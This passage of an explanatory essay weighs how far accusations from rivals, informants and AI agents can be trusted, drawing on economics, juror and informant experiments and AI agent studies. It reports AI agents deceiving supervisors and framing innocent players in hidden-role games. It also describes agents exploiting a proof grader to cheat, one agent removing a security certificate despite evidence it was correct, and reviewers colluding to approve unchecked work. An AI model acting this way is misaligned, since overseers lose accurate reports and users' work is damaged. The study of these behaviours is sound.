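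The table gives the judges' estimated earnings per question in cents. The "weaker" judges had SAT mathematics scores below the group's median, and a question counted as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone got it right. The maximum was 50 cents per question, but one estimate is slightly higher because the estimates come from a statistical model.

| What the judges heard | Weaker judges | Stronger judges | Easy questions | Hard questions |
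|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two rival experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Rivals who exchanged reasons freely | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Rivals, $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Rivals, $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Rivals, half of statements checked | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Rivals, half checked, $1 penalty if caught | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| Rivals, half checked, $2 penalty if caught | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
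| Rivals, all statements checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Rivalry alone did little to help the weaker judges. Most of its benefit came from questions that both experts answered correctly, which raised a judge's chance of being correct by 37 percentage points. Judges seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth. That assumption was nearly always correct, since both experts lied on the same question only twice. Agreement between two suspects would be weaker evidence, because guilty partners can both gain from the same lie.

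The $1 penalty for lying worked better than the payoffs would suggest. It raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 41 percentage points, almost as much as the $15 penalty, which raised it by 44. A misleading expert gained 50 cents for each judge who chose the wrong answer and lost 50 cents for each who chose the right one, so switching one judge to the wrong answer was worth $1. With the usual 11 judges, a lie could be worth up to $11, so only the $15 penalty made honesty the best choice in every case. Under the $1 penalty, an expert who could fool two judges still profited from lying.

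Many participants apparently needed only a small reason to be honest. An AI agent whose training rewarded it for escaping blame might not share their reluctance to lie. The experimenters also knew the answer in these rounds, so every lie drew the penalty. The probability of exposure in the earlier break-even formula was therefore 1, which is rarely true of an accusation about an unrecorded act.

Checking half the statements was closer to real conditions, but the results were erratic. Without a penalty, the checks did not make experts significantly more truthful, and judges lost money on hard questions. The checks may have lent undeserved credibility to the lies they missed. On hard questions, judges earned 43 cents with a $1 penalty but only 14 cents with a $2 penalty. No obvious theory explains why the larger penalty worked so much worse, so individual figures in these rows deserve little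 weight.

The rounds in which experts gave reasons most closely resemble AI debate. The helpful expert always told the truth and the misleading expert always lied, so they always contradicted each other. On easy questions, judges who heard reasons still earned much more than judges who heard only answers. On hard questions, they earned 12 cents, about the same as without the reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow or that the experts fell back on accusing each other of lying. They didn't measure how often this happened, but their explanation fits the rest of the pattern, because a judge who can follow one step of the working can tell which expert is wrong, but otherwise has only the experts' accusations to go on.

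### Students, small stakes and real evidence

The main reason for using a mathematics question is that the experimenters can look up the answer. Boudreau and McCubbins also argue that jurors, like their participants, have some knowledge, some doubt and often little personal stake. But 50 cents is a small incentive. Some judges ignored the statements even when the experimenters guaranteed that every one was true. In informal conversations afterwards, people who had behaved oddly said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen.

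The comparison is weaker for the parties than for the judges. The experts, like the debaters in the AI experiments, had no misconduct to hide and little to lose. They also always knew the answer, while an innocent suspect may not know who is guilty.

Experiments with mock jurors and more realistic evidence have given less encouraging results. According to *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors and expert witnesses, opposing experts identify flaws when the other side relies on poor research. But jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, and no better at telling good methods from bad. Cross-examination didn't seem to help them either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that opposing experts and cross-examination help jurors notice flaws in research only some of the time.

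In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi present a theoretical model in which each party can question the other to persuade the court that its opponent withheld evidence. Without safeguards, this questioning made the court's decisions worse.

People's satisfaction with a procedure is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) asked people how much truth and justice they thought the adversarial and inquisitorial systems delivered. Their opinion of the adversarial system depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their opinion of the inquisitorial one did not.

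### Tullock's objection and the replies to it

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that one side in every adversarial dispute works to mislead the judge. Suppose each party does 40 percent of the work in a case and the court does 20 percent. If one party is in the wrong, 40 percent of all the work pushes the judge away from the truth. If the court did 80 percent of the work and each party did 10 percent, that share would fall to 10 percent.

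Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, formalizes the concern about waste by modeling a lawsuit as a contest in which each side chooses how much to spend on winning. Procedure in the model ranges from fully inquisitorial to fully adversarial, and the parties' total spending rises as it becomes more adversarial.

One argument for adversarial fact-finding is that the parties often know more than an official could find out for the same money. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh this advantage against the official's neutrality. In their model, the official averages all the evidence collected, while the adversarial judge relies on the piece most favourable to each side. Suppose five witnesses put a car's speed at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The average and the midpoint between the two extremes are both 50. If the last witness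 says 110 instead, the average is 60 but the midpoint is 75. Relying on extremes can therefore produce large errors, but collecting them may cost less. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

In Shin's model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, an arbitrator does better by hearing both interested parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. So the case for the adversarial procedure doesn't have to depend entirely on the parties knowing more than the arbitrator.

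Boudreau and McCubbins name Tullock among the critics their results contradict. Their best evidence is from the rounds with reasons, where one expert lied every time and the judges still did better than people working alone. This shows that judges can gain from a contest in which half the effort is dishonest. But the experiments included no neutral investigator, so they can't support the further advice that reformers needn't consider an inquisitorial system.

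In his arithmetic, Tullock assumes that one party is in the right. If A and B deleted the file together, both may work to mislead the judge, and then neither party's effort goes toward the truth. If a clean-up script deleted it, an investigator who can read the script's history could settle the case without hearing from either party.

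## Experiments in which people are rewarded for incriminating someone

Psychologists who study informants have offered people rewards for saying that someone else did something wrong, and have asked mock jurors to judge such statements. They mostly study secondary confessions, in which one person incriminates another, often by reporting that the other confessed. Rewards tended to increase false accusations, and in one experiment they also increased true ones. Mock jurors who knew about a reward often trusted the accuser less, but this didn't always change their verdicts.

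### Blaming a partner for a computer crash

The usual method began as a way to study why people confess to things they haven't done. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a reaction-time task on a computer and warned them that pressing a certain key would crash it. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent and denied it at first. In some sessions, a confederate (someone secretly working for the experimenters) claimed to have seen the student press it. Overall, 69 percent signed a confession.

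Swanner, Beike and Cole (2010) adapted the method to study informants. Each participant read text aloud while a confederate posing as their partner typed it. After the crash, the partner either admitted or denied hitting the forbidden key. In another room, the experimenter asked the participant to sign a statement that the partner had admitted hitting it. Some participants also learned that whoever caused the crash would have to come back for a second session, and that they could avoid this by signing.

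The University of Arkansas's *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information* reports that the experiment had 129 participants. The incentive made participants more likely to sign the statement when the partner had denied hitting the key, but not when the partner had admitted it. Beike concluded that the incentive had brought forward "not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic". The data don't really support the claim about reluctant informants, because 87 to 90 percent of participants who heard an admission signed, leaving very few who were reluctant for the incentive to persuade.

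In this experiment, a statement counts as true if it accurately reports what the partner said. A judge who relied on an accurate report could still be wrong about the cause of the crash, because the experimenters had programmed it. The incentive also affected how participants described the partner's conduct. Some who signed without an incentive added that the crash was an honest mistake, for example because the test went too fast. Participants with an incentive did not show this pattern. In the deleted-file example, agent A might truthfully report that agent B deleted the file but leave out that B had misread an instruction.

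Loyalty to the suspect doesn't seem to prevent false accusations. *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure* (Robertson and Winkelman, 2017) describes a follow-up study by Swanner and Beike of informants who were loyal to the suspect. An incentive again increased false statements but not true ones. Sixty percent of the informants were willing to say they had heard a confession when they had heard a denial.

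A false accusation can also lead an innocent person to confess. In a later crash experiment by Kassin and Perillo, described in PBS's *Study Offers Disturbing False Confession Insights*, about a quarter of innocent participants confessed when the experimenter accused them. When another person in the room claimed to have seen them press the key, 80 percent confessed. If AI agents react similarly, B might confess because A falsely claimed to have watched it delete the file. The judge would then have two statements against B: A's lie and the confession it caused.

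The way an investigator asks questions also affects how often innocent people confess. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 laboratory studies of people accused of wrongdoing. The odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high when the interviewer assumed guilt and pressed for a confession as when the interviewer tried to gather information. If 10 percent of innocent people confessed to an interviewer who was gathering information, about 33 percent would confess to one who assumed guilt. Pressing for a confession did not produce more true confessions.

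### How larger offers affect the value of an accusation

In the crash experiments, participants either had an incentive or didn't, but Robertson and Winkelman varied the size of the incentive. They asked 440 people recruited online to imagine facing up to three years in prison for a minor felony, such as drunk driving or buying stolen car parts. In the scenario, the prosecutor wanted them to testify that a murder suspect in the next cell had confessed. Some participants read that they had heard him confess, and the others read that they had not.

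Both groups knew the same details of the murder, either from the confession or from news coverage, so a liar could give as detailed an account as an honest witness.

The prosecutor made up to four offers, each better than the last, and stopped once the participant accepted. At every stage, a defence lawyer warned that false testimony was a serious crime. The table shows the percentage of participants who had agreed to testify by each stage. The last two columns show the likelihood ratio and the belief of a judge who starts with even odds, both calculated from those percentages.

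| Latest offer | Agreed, if he confessed | Agreed, if he didn't | Likelihood ratio | Judge's belief that he confessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentence | 75% | 7% | 10.7 | 91% |
| Even shorter sentence, no fines | 78% | 10% | 7.8 | 89% |
| Full immunity | 92% | 15% | 6.1 | 86% |
| Immunity and a few thousand dollars a month | 94% | 20% | 4.7 | 82% |

Better offers brought out more true and false testimony, but false testimony increased proportionally more. An accusation was still fairly informative after the last offer, because four in five participants who had no true testimony to give refused to lie.

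Testimony from witnesses who held out for a better deal was much weaker evidence. Of the participants with true testimony, 19 percent refused the first offer and accepted a later one, compared with 13 percent of those who would have been lying. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which would raise a judge's belief that the testimony is true from 50 to 59 percent. A judge who knows which offers a witness turned down can give the testimony less weight.

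Robertson and Winkelman argue that an accusation made for a reward has no value as evidence if the prosecutor can keep raising the reward, since it shows only that the reward was high enough. They compare such a witness to an actor announcing a battle on stage, whom nobody would treat as a source of news. Their own results are less bleak because the offers stopped before most potential liars gave in. They acknowledge that a limit on rewards, combined with people's reluctance to lie, could preserve some of the testimony's value.

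A prosecutor who asks many possible witnesses is also likely to find a false accuser. If one in five people would lie, and each decides independently, asking a dozen gives a 93 percent chance of finding at least one who will. If the confession was real and all twelve heard it, at least one would almost certainly testify, so testimony from at least one of them has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. The judge would learn much more from how many of the twelve refused. For the same reason, an operator that questions agents until one blames B should record the others' answers, although copies of the same model might all give the same answer.

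Robertson and Winkelman believe that real prisoners would lie more often than their participants, who only had to imagine the situation. People tend to overestimate how well they will behave. In one study that Robertson and Winkelman cite, 90 percent of participants predicted that they would vote, but only 66 percent did. The same optimism could have inflated the rate of true testimony, since few people like to think they would protect a murderer. If more people lie in practice and fewer report real confessions, the likelihood ratios in the table are too high.

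Jenkins, Le Grand and colleagues (2023), in *A Snitching Enterprise*, found similar rates of false testimony against a fellow inmate. In their first study, 99 participants received up to four increasing offers, and 27 percent agreed to lie. In the second, 289 participants received one offer each, either the smallest or the largest, and 17 percent agreed to lie. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because someone in the first study could refuse three times and still count as willing. Neither study had a comparable group with true testimony to give, so the percentages can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

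### Witnesses who could face charges in the same case

Robertson and Winkelman's second experiment, with 209 participants, is closer to a dispute between two suspects than the jailhouse experiment, in which the witness had nothing to do with the murder. Participants imagined being an aide to a governor who had appointed a company's chief executive to a state board after the executive gave $500,000 to a political campaign. The FBI wanted the aide to testify that the two men had explicitly agreed to trade the appointment for the donation. Participants knew that there had been no such agreement. Their lawyer told them that if they refused to testify, they might be charged themselves and sentenced to 20 years or more.

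At the first request, 41 percent agreed to lie. After the lawyer reminded participants of the risk, another 14 percent agreed, for a total of 55 percent. Fear of prosecution may explain why this is much higher than the 20 percent in the murder case. But the lie was also smaller, because the payment and the appointment had really happened, and it couldn't lead to an execution. Robertson and Winkelman suggest that some participants may have found the governor's conduct bad enough to justify a conviction.

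By the end of this experiment, 59 percent of those offered full immunity had agreed to lie, compared with 51 percent of those offered probation. Robertson and Winkelman take this as support for their view that larger rewards cause more lying, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

They then tested a possible remedy with the same story. Some participants would receive immunity only if they supported the FBI's theory. Others received it before being questioned and would keep it whatever they said. In the first group, 51 percent were willing to lie, compared with 28 percent in the second. It isn't clear why so many in the second group would lie with nothing to gain. They may have wanted to please the investigators or read the story carelessly.

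Any participant who reported a bribe in this experiment would have been lying, but the results still set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Even if every aide would report a real bribe, the ratio could be at most 1/0.51, or about 2.0, with conditional immunity, and 1/0.28, or about 3.6, with unconditional immunity. A judge who started with even odds could then be at most 66 percent sure of the bribe in the first case and 78 percent sure in the second.

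An operator could try something similar with AI agents by promising A, before questioning it, that its answers won't affect its permissions or lead to retraining. If A believed the promise, it would have less reason to blame B. But the operator would have to keep the promise even if A turned out to be guilty, which would weaken the deterrent for other agents.

### What jurors do when they know about the reward

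Other participants in the same experiment acted as jurors. Of those who heard the aide testify, 44 percent convicted when the immunity was conditional and 50 percent when it was unconditional, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 percent convicted without the aide's testimony. The jurors therefore treated the two kinds of witness almost alike, although one was nearly twice as likely to lie. Shaw (2021), in *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony*, points out that jurors in both groups read that the aide had received immunity "in exchange for her testimony", so they may not have understood that the unconditional version left her free to say anything.

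Shaw also reviews earlier experiments on informants. Neuschatz and colleagues (2008) had mock jurors read a transcript from the trial of a man accused of murdering three boys. In some versions, an informant said the defendant had confessed. Some jurors also learned that the informant was getting five years off his sentence, or $10,000 if he wasn't a prisoner or an accomplice. In the first experiment, adding an informant raised the conviction rate from about 31 to 65 percent, but learning of a reward made no significant difference. In 2012, Neuschatz and colleagues again found no effect, even when the informant had already testified in 20 other cases for rewards.

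Two later teams did find that jurors convicted less often when the informant had been rewarded. Maeder and Pica (2014) used sentence reductions of six months, one year or two years as the reward. Neither the size of the reduction nor an expert's warning that people tend to underestimate the influence of rewards had a direct effect on verdicts. Maeder and Yamamoto (2017) also varied the race of the defendant and the informant.

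Shaw then ran her own, larger experiment, based on a different murder case. In it, 886 people read about the evidence, and most also watched a seven-minute video of an informant's testimony. The table compares her results with those of the earlier experiments, some of which she had to estimate from the published figures.

| Experiment | Jurors compared | Convicted, no reward | Convicted, reward |
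|---|---|---|---|
| Neuschatz and colleagues 2008, students | 144 | 76% | 71% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues 2008, community members | 152 | 53% | 58% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues 2008, second experiment | 152 | 73% | 80% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues 2012, first experiment | 148 | 71% | 70% |
| Neuschatz and colleagues 2012, second experiment | 204 | 66% | 70% |
| Maeder and Pica 2014 | 128 | 63% | 39% |
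| Maeder and Yamamoto 2017 | 500 | 44% | 35% |
| Shaw 2021 | 528 | 49% | 39% |

In each of the two largest experiments, a reward lowered the conviction rate by about 10 percentage points. The 24-point drop in Maeder and Pica's experiment is less certain because only 30 jurors heard from an informant without a reward. The experiments by Neuschatz and colleagues were too small to rule out a modest effect. The first had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Still, in three of their five comparisons, jurors convicted slightly more often when there was a reward.

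The informant in Shaw's experiment was serving a 20-year sentence. When he said he was getting one year off, 43 percent of jurors convicted, and when he said he was getting ten years off, 35 percent did. This difference could be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether jurors respond to the size of a reward. In another version, he said nobody had promised him anything but he hoped for leniency, and 40 percent convicted. Among jurors who never heard from him, 27 percent convicted.

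Some researchers have blamed jurors' weak response to rewards on the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. A juror who makes this error might decide that the informant testified because he is a decent person. Shaw doubts this explanation. In Maeder and Pica's experiment, 78 percent of jurors explained the testimony by circumstances when there was a reward, compared with 30 percent when there wasn't. The classification of jurors' answers is also debatable, because an answer such as "he wanted to help" could refer to the informant's character or to his response to a terrible crime.

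A judge who learns of a reward should usually give an accusation less weight without ignoring it. The figures from the jailhouse experiment imply that a judge's confidence in an accusation should fall from 91 to 82 percent when the offer goes from the smallest to the largest. But most juror experiments didn't measure how often a witness in the same situation would lie, so they can't establish how much less weight jurors should have given the accusation.

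Disclosing a reward can also change what the accuser does. Robertson and Winkelman describe an experiment by Cain and colleagues in which advisers earned more if other people made high estimates. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did worse. But when Robertson and Winkelman reminded would-be witnesses in the governor's case that the jury would learn of their deal, the reminder didn't change how many agreed to lie. They also describe an experiment that may be more relevant to rival suspects, in which Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers gave more biased advice when they thought the person they were advising had other sources of information. A might similarly exaggerate more if it knows that the judge will also hear from B.

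### When both suspects have a motive to lie

Shaw describes experiments by Bond and colleagues in which judges identified lies with 97 to 99 percent accuracy once they knew which speakers had an incentive to lie. In the first experiment, judges without this information were right only 51 to 58 percent of the time. But the speakers lied whenever they had an incentive to and never otherwise, so the judges could ignore everything else. If two people both gain by blaming each other, both have a motive to lie, and knowing this doesn't help the judge tell which of them is lying.

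Pointing out specific flaws in an accusation may help more. DeLoach and colleagues (2020), also reviewed by Shaw, had 384 students listen to versions of a trial in which the informant was always receiving a five-year sentence reduction. Convictions fell from 39 to 24 percent when the defence showed that the informant had contradicted his earlier statement about the weapon. They fell from 37 to 27 percent when the defence explained how he could have learned a secret detail of the crime without hearing a confession. Evidence that he came forward only after learning about the possible reduction had no significant effect.

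The contradiction and the secret detail both gave jurors something they could assess without deciding whether the informant was a good person. A judge could similarly compare A's statements over time, or check whether A could have learned from the repository what it claims B told it. But the evidence is mixed. In a 2020 experiment by Wetmore and colleagues with 454 people, the conviction rate was 52 percent when the informant gave vague details and was getting a reduced sentence, and 59 percent when a more reliable informant got no reward. The difference wasn't significant, and special instructions on how to assess informants didn't affect verdicts either.

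An accusation can also change how people interpret other evidence. In a 2021 experiment that Shaw reviews, Jenkins and others asked 296 people to act as jurors in an armed robbery case and compare two handwriting samples. Those who heard an informant give accurate, consistent details about the crime thought the samples looked more alike than did those who heard an inconsistent informant, although the testimony had nothing to do with the handwriting.

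This could undermine corroboration, meaning evidence for an accusation that does not come from the accuser. A judge who hears A's story before reading an ambiguous log may think the log supports the story more than it does. An operator could have one reviewer interpret the log and write down a conclusion before anyone hears what A and B say about each other.

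## Experiments in which AI agents accuse, report or cover for each other

Researchers have also tested AI agents that can accuse, report or protect one another. In games that reward a guilty player for escaping blame, the guilty player often accuses an innocent one, though discussion still tends to help the group. Agents in simulated workplaces name the wrong party even when they gain nothing by it, and an AI auditor mostly repeats what they say. Two experiments let agents respond to real rule-breaking. In one, about a quarter of the agents acted against it, while in the other nearly every pair ended up breaking the rule together.

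### Games that reward deflecting blame

In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), language models play a murder mystery game. The players search a locked house for a key, and one of them has secret instructions to kill the others. After a murder, any player who was in the same room learns who did it. The survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish, so the killer has to steer the vote toward someone else. In one game, Sally said she had seen Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena replied that she had been in the bathroom and that Sally was trying to frame her.

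Discussion helped the group as a whole. Players running on GPT-3.5 banished the killer in 32 of 100 games without discussion and 43 of 100 with it. For players running on the older GPT-3 Curie, the rate rose from 33 to 55 percent. But Curie's eyewitnesses became less accurate, voting for the killer 82 percent of the time without discussion and 70 percent with it.

Both results can hold because an eyewitness already knows who the killer is. It learns nothing new from discussion, and the killer gets a chance to talk it out of what it saw. Players who saw nothing have no other source of information, and they became 22 percentage points more likely to vote for the killer. If 20 of 100 innocent voters saw the murder, a 12-point fall in their accuracy means about two fewer correct votes, while a 22-point rise among the other 80 means about 18 more.

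GPT-3.5's gain of 11 points could be due to chance, because 200 games are too few to rule that out. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly, with or without discussion, so the harm to eyewitnesses may have been a weakness of a very limited model. All these models are far behind current ones, but O'Gara also found that the better models were harder to catch. When he compared pairs of killers against the same opponents, players banished the more advanced killer in 36 percent of games on average and the less advanced one in 51 percent. The difference came mainly from players who hadn't seen the murder, and a judge is in the same position.

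In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a version of *Among Us* in which crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an impostor tries to kill them. A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion and a vote. After each message, the software polls the crewmates on whom they would vote for. A crewmate earns a reward if its message shifts the others' votes toward the real impostor. The researchers also trained crewmates to identify the impostor from the messages they received.

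The trained crewmates learned to accuse suspects directly and give evidence. They won twice as often as crewmates trained by standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained models more than four times their size. Sarkar and colleagues contrast their game with *Mafia*, in which nobody can test what a player says. In *Among Us*, if Red claims to have been in the east room, a player who was there can contradict the claim.

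The reward also helps explain why these accusations were useful, because crewmates gained by leading the others to the right answer, whereas a guilty suspect gains by misleading them. The training requires software with a record of who the impostor is, and an operator who already knew who had deleted a file wouldn't need to ask the agents. The operator could still train agents on staged incidents and hope that they behaved the same way in real ones.

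A model that is good at catching liars isn't always good at lying. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games, six of them with hidden roles, and rated the models on a scale like the one used for chess players. In *Resistance*, hidden spies sabotage a team's missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of any model at hunting spies (1296) but a middling rating as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was also middling as a spy (1050) but had the lowest rating as a hunter (603).

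In most of the hidden-role games, the smallest models did not reliably beat chance when voting for hidden opponents. A weak judge in an AI debate may likewise do little better than chance if it has only the suspects' statements. None of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026, so a current leading model may well be better at identifying hidden opponents.

The rules of these games also settle much of what an investigator would have to find out. They guarantee that one of the players is guilty, whereas the damage in a real incident might have been caused by a clean-up script. Lying is also part of the game, so a model that lies as the killer is following its instructions and might not lie about its own work.

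### When agents report faults in their own work

*LH-DECEPTION* describes an experiment closer to ordinary work. One agent, the worker, carries out a long series of tasks while a second agent supervises it, gives feedback and tracks how far it trusts the worker. The worker can hide its failures from the supervisor. An independent auditor then reads the whole record to find when and how the worker deceived the supervisor. Across 11 leading models, the amount of deception varied by model and rose when events put more pressure on the worker. Some deceptions were linked across many exchanges, so a test of a single exchange would have missed them.

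An agent may also give a biased account of a failure without meaning to deceive. Psychologists have found that people tend to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar discrepancy in language models. If agent B deleted a test file, B might sincerely blame a confusing instruction while agent A just as sincerely blames B's carelessness.

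*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested whether agents avoid blaming their own side. Six agents handled successive steps in a supply chain, from certifying the raw material to receiving the goods at a shop, and each filed a report. In half the runs, the software introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. An agent that noticed something wrong could name the step where it thought the fault began. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies, depending on the version of the experiment.

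The table shows how often agents named the right step.

| Agents | Companies | Right when the fault began in the agent's own company | Right when it began in another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5% | 63.8% |

The agents' position in the chain explains the gap, although they appear to be protecting their employers. With six companies, a fault in an agent's own company always began at that agent's step. The agent saw the fault in the material it received and naturally assumed that it came from earlier in the chain.

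Arslan checked this using the version in which one company ran all six steps, so no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent, depending only on where the fault had entered. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same with one company as with three.

A judge could easily make the same mistake about A and B. An innocent A that finds the test file gone will probably blame whoever worked before it, and a guilty A would do the same. Other accusations come from habit. When the fault was a missing record, GPT-4.1 mini named the first step 95 percent of the time, so its accusation carried almost no information. But Arslan's agents gained nothing by blaming another company, so the experiment can't rule out that agents with something to lose would avoid blaming themselves.

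### An auditor that repeats the accusation

Arslan then gave the reports to a different model, which acted as auditor and had to identify the step where the fault began. In 95 percent of cases, it named a step that one of the agents had already suggested. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reports, no agent suggested the right step in 59.5 percent of cases. The auditor was right in only 4.1 percent of those cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing at random among the five possible steps. When the same auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it was right in 60.3 percent of those cases.

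To see how much harm the accusations themselves did, Arslan deleted from each report the phrase that named a suspected step and kept the agent's observations.

| Who wrote the reports | Agents' suggestions | Auditor right, with suggestions | Auditor right, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
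| Claude Haiku 4.5 | correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Hiding the suggestions helped a lot when the agents were wrong and did some harm when they were right. On these figures, hiding them does more good than harm overall if the agents are wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. An operator can estimate that share in advance by testing the agents on faults whose origin is already known.

Using a stronger model as the auditor did not reliably fix the problem. When shown GPT-4.1 mini's wrong suggestions, GPT-5 was right 5.0 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 13.5 percent of the time. Without the suggestions, their accuracy rose to 28.1 and 52.5 percent. Arslan also repeated the experiment with agents that build, test and release software. Hiding wrong suggestions raised the original auditor's accuracy by 48 to 61 points, and hiding correct ones did not clearly lower it.

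The auditor almost never started an accusation. In 7,996 runs with no fault and no complaint from any agent, it blamed nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a faultless run, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4 percent of cases when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reports and 62.6 percent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A guilty agent could exploit an auditor like this by filing the only accusation.

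Arslan suggests putting observations and conclusions in separate fields of a report, so that an operator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. For A and B, the operator could show the auditor the log and what each agent observed, but not whom each agent blames. The auditor would then have to decide for itself who deleted the file.

### Why a denial and an admission can both mislead

An innocent agent that accepts blame may also damage correct work by trying to fix it. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, agents faced false accusations about correct work and could then change it. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5 percent of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1 percent. The agents that accepted blame most readily didn't always do the most damage. Kimi-K3 and Hy3 accepted blame equally often, but Kimi-K3 damaged the work in 23.4 percent of runs and Hy3 in 30.7 percent.

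Some of the stronger models cited the evidence that the work was correct, then did damage. In one task, a manager told GPT-5.6 Sol that an approved security certificate was causing a fault. The agent recognised that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable the site's secure connection, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence left the certificate in place and asked its provider to check.

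A repair like this can also mislead a judge by changing the evidence. Suppose A falsely accuses B of deleting the test file, and B responds by rewriting the tests around it. The log now shows B altering tests, and a judge who reads only the latest entries may mistake the repair for a cover-up.

The next table shows how much weight an admission deserves if a guilty agent of the same kind would confess 60 percent of the time and the judge starts with even odds of guilt. For innocent agents, it uses the measured confession rates.

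| Model | Accepts blame when innocent | Judge's belief in guilt after an admission | Judge's belief in guilt after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 94% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 59% | 40% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 47% | 56% |

An admission by Claude Sonnet 5 would be strong evidence of guilt, but an admission by Qwen-3.5-9B would be weak evidence of innocence, because innocent Qwen agents would confess more often than guilty ones.

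A guilty agent that expects punishment would probably confess much less than 60 percent of the time. If guilty agents never confessed, every admission would come from an innocent one, and a denial would barely change the judge's belief that Claude Sonnet 5 is guilty, leaving it at 51 percent. Innocent agents might also confess less if confessing had consequences for them, so an operator would need to measure both rates under realistic consequences.

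Instructions can reduce false admissions. Mao and colleagues told agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 not to undo verified work without new evidence that somebody could check in the workspace. The share of runs in which the agent accepted false blame fell from 39.4 to 17.3 percent, and the share with damage fell from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. In another version, software blocked destructive commands when an agent's recent messages looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence, which cut the share of runs with damage to 10.8 percent. Blocking these commands would also preserve evidence for a judge who arrived later.

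### DeepMind's whistleblowers

Agents have denounced real rule-breaking without being told to. In September 2026, six researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and hadn't planned to test for cheating, according to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026). They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

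The agents could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study. The instructions told the agents to collaborate and not to bypass the grader. They also said that a submission containing a bypass attempt would receive zero credit, but only the grader enforced the ban.

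The group honestly solved 37 of the problems in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, others copied its method, and 27 minutes later no problems remained. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated. About a quarter acted against the cheating. The Indian Express reports that they audited the false proofs, warned other agents publicly and privately, staged boycotts, filed formal complaints and proposed fixes for the grader.

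These accusations were unusually easy to check because the disputed proofs were in the library, where any agent could read them. The accusers did have a stake, since every problem a cheat claimed was one fewer for the others to solve. But a false accusation would have gained them little, because only the grader could reject a proof.

The lack of sanctions limits what the study can show about suspects. A complaint couldn't get a cheat shut down, so the cheats had little reason to blame somebody else, and the whistleblowers had little retaliation to fear. Even so, most agents neither cheated nor objected (about six in ten, if no agent did both). The study also covers only one run with one model, so the proportions could differ widely another time.

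The DeepMind researchers recommend using graduated sanctions and letting the agents help choose the rules. They also want developers to provide channels that the agents will want to use and that people can monitor, because agents without such channels may create hidden ones. Sanctions would give whistleblowers more influence, but would also give a guilty agent more to gain from a false accusation.

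### Reviewers that approved work they had not checked

In another September 2026 study, *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech had agents review each other's work. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the set-up.

1. Two agents each complete a task, such as testing code or searching a database.
2. They exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log.
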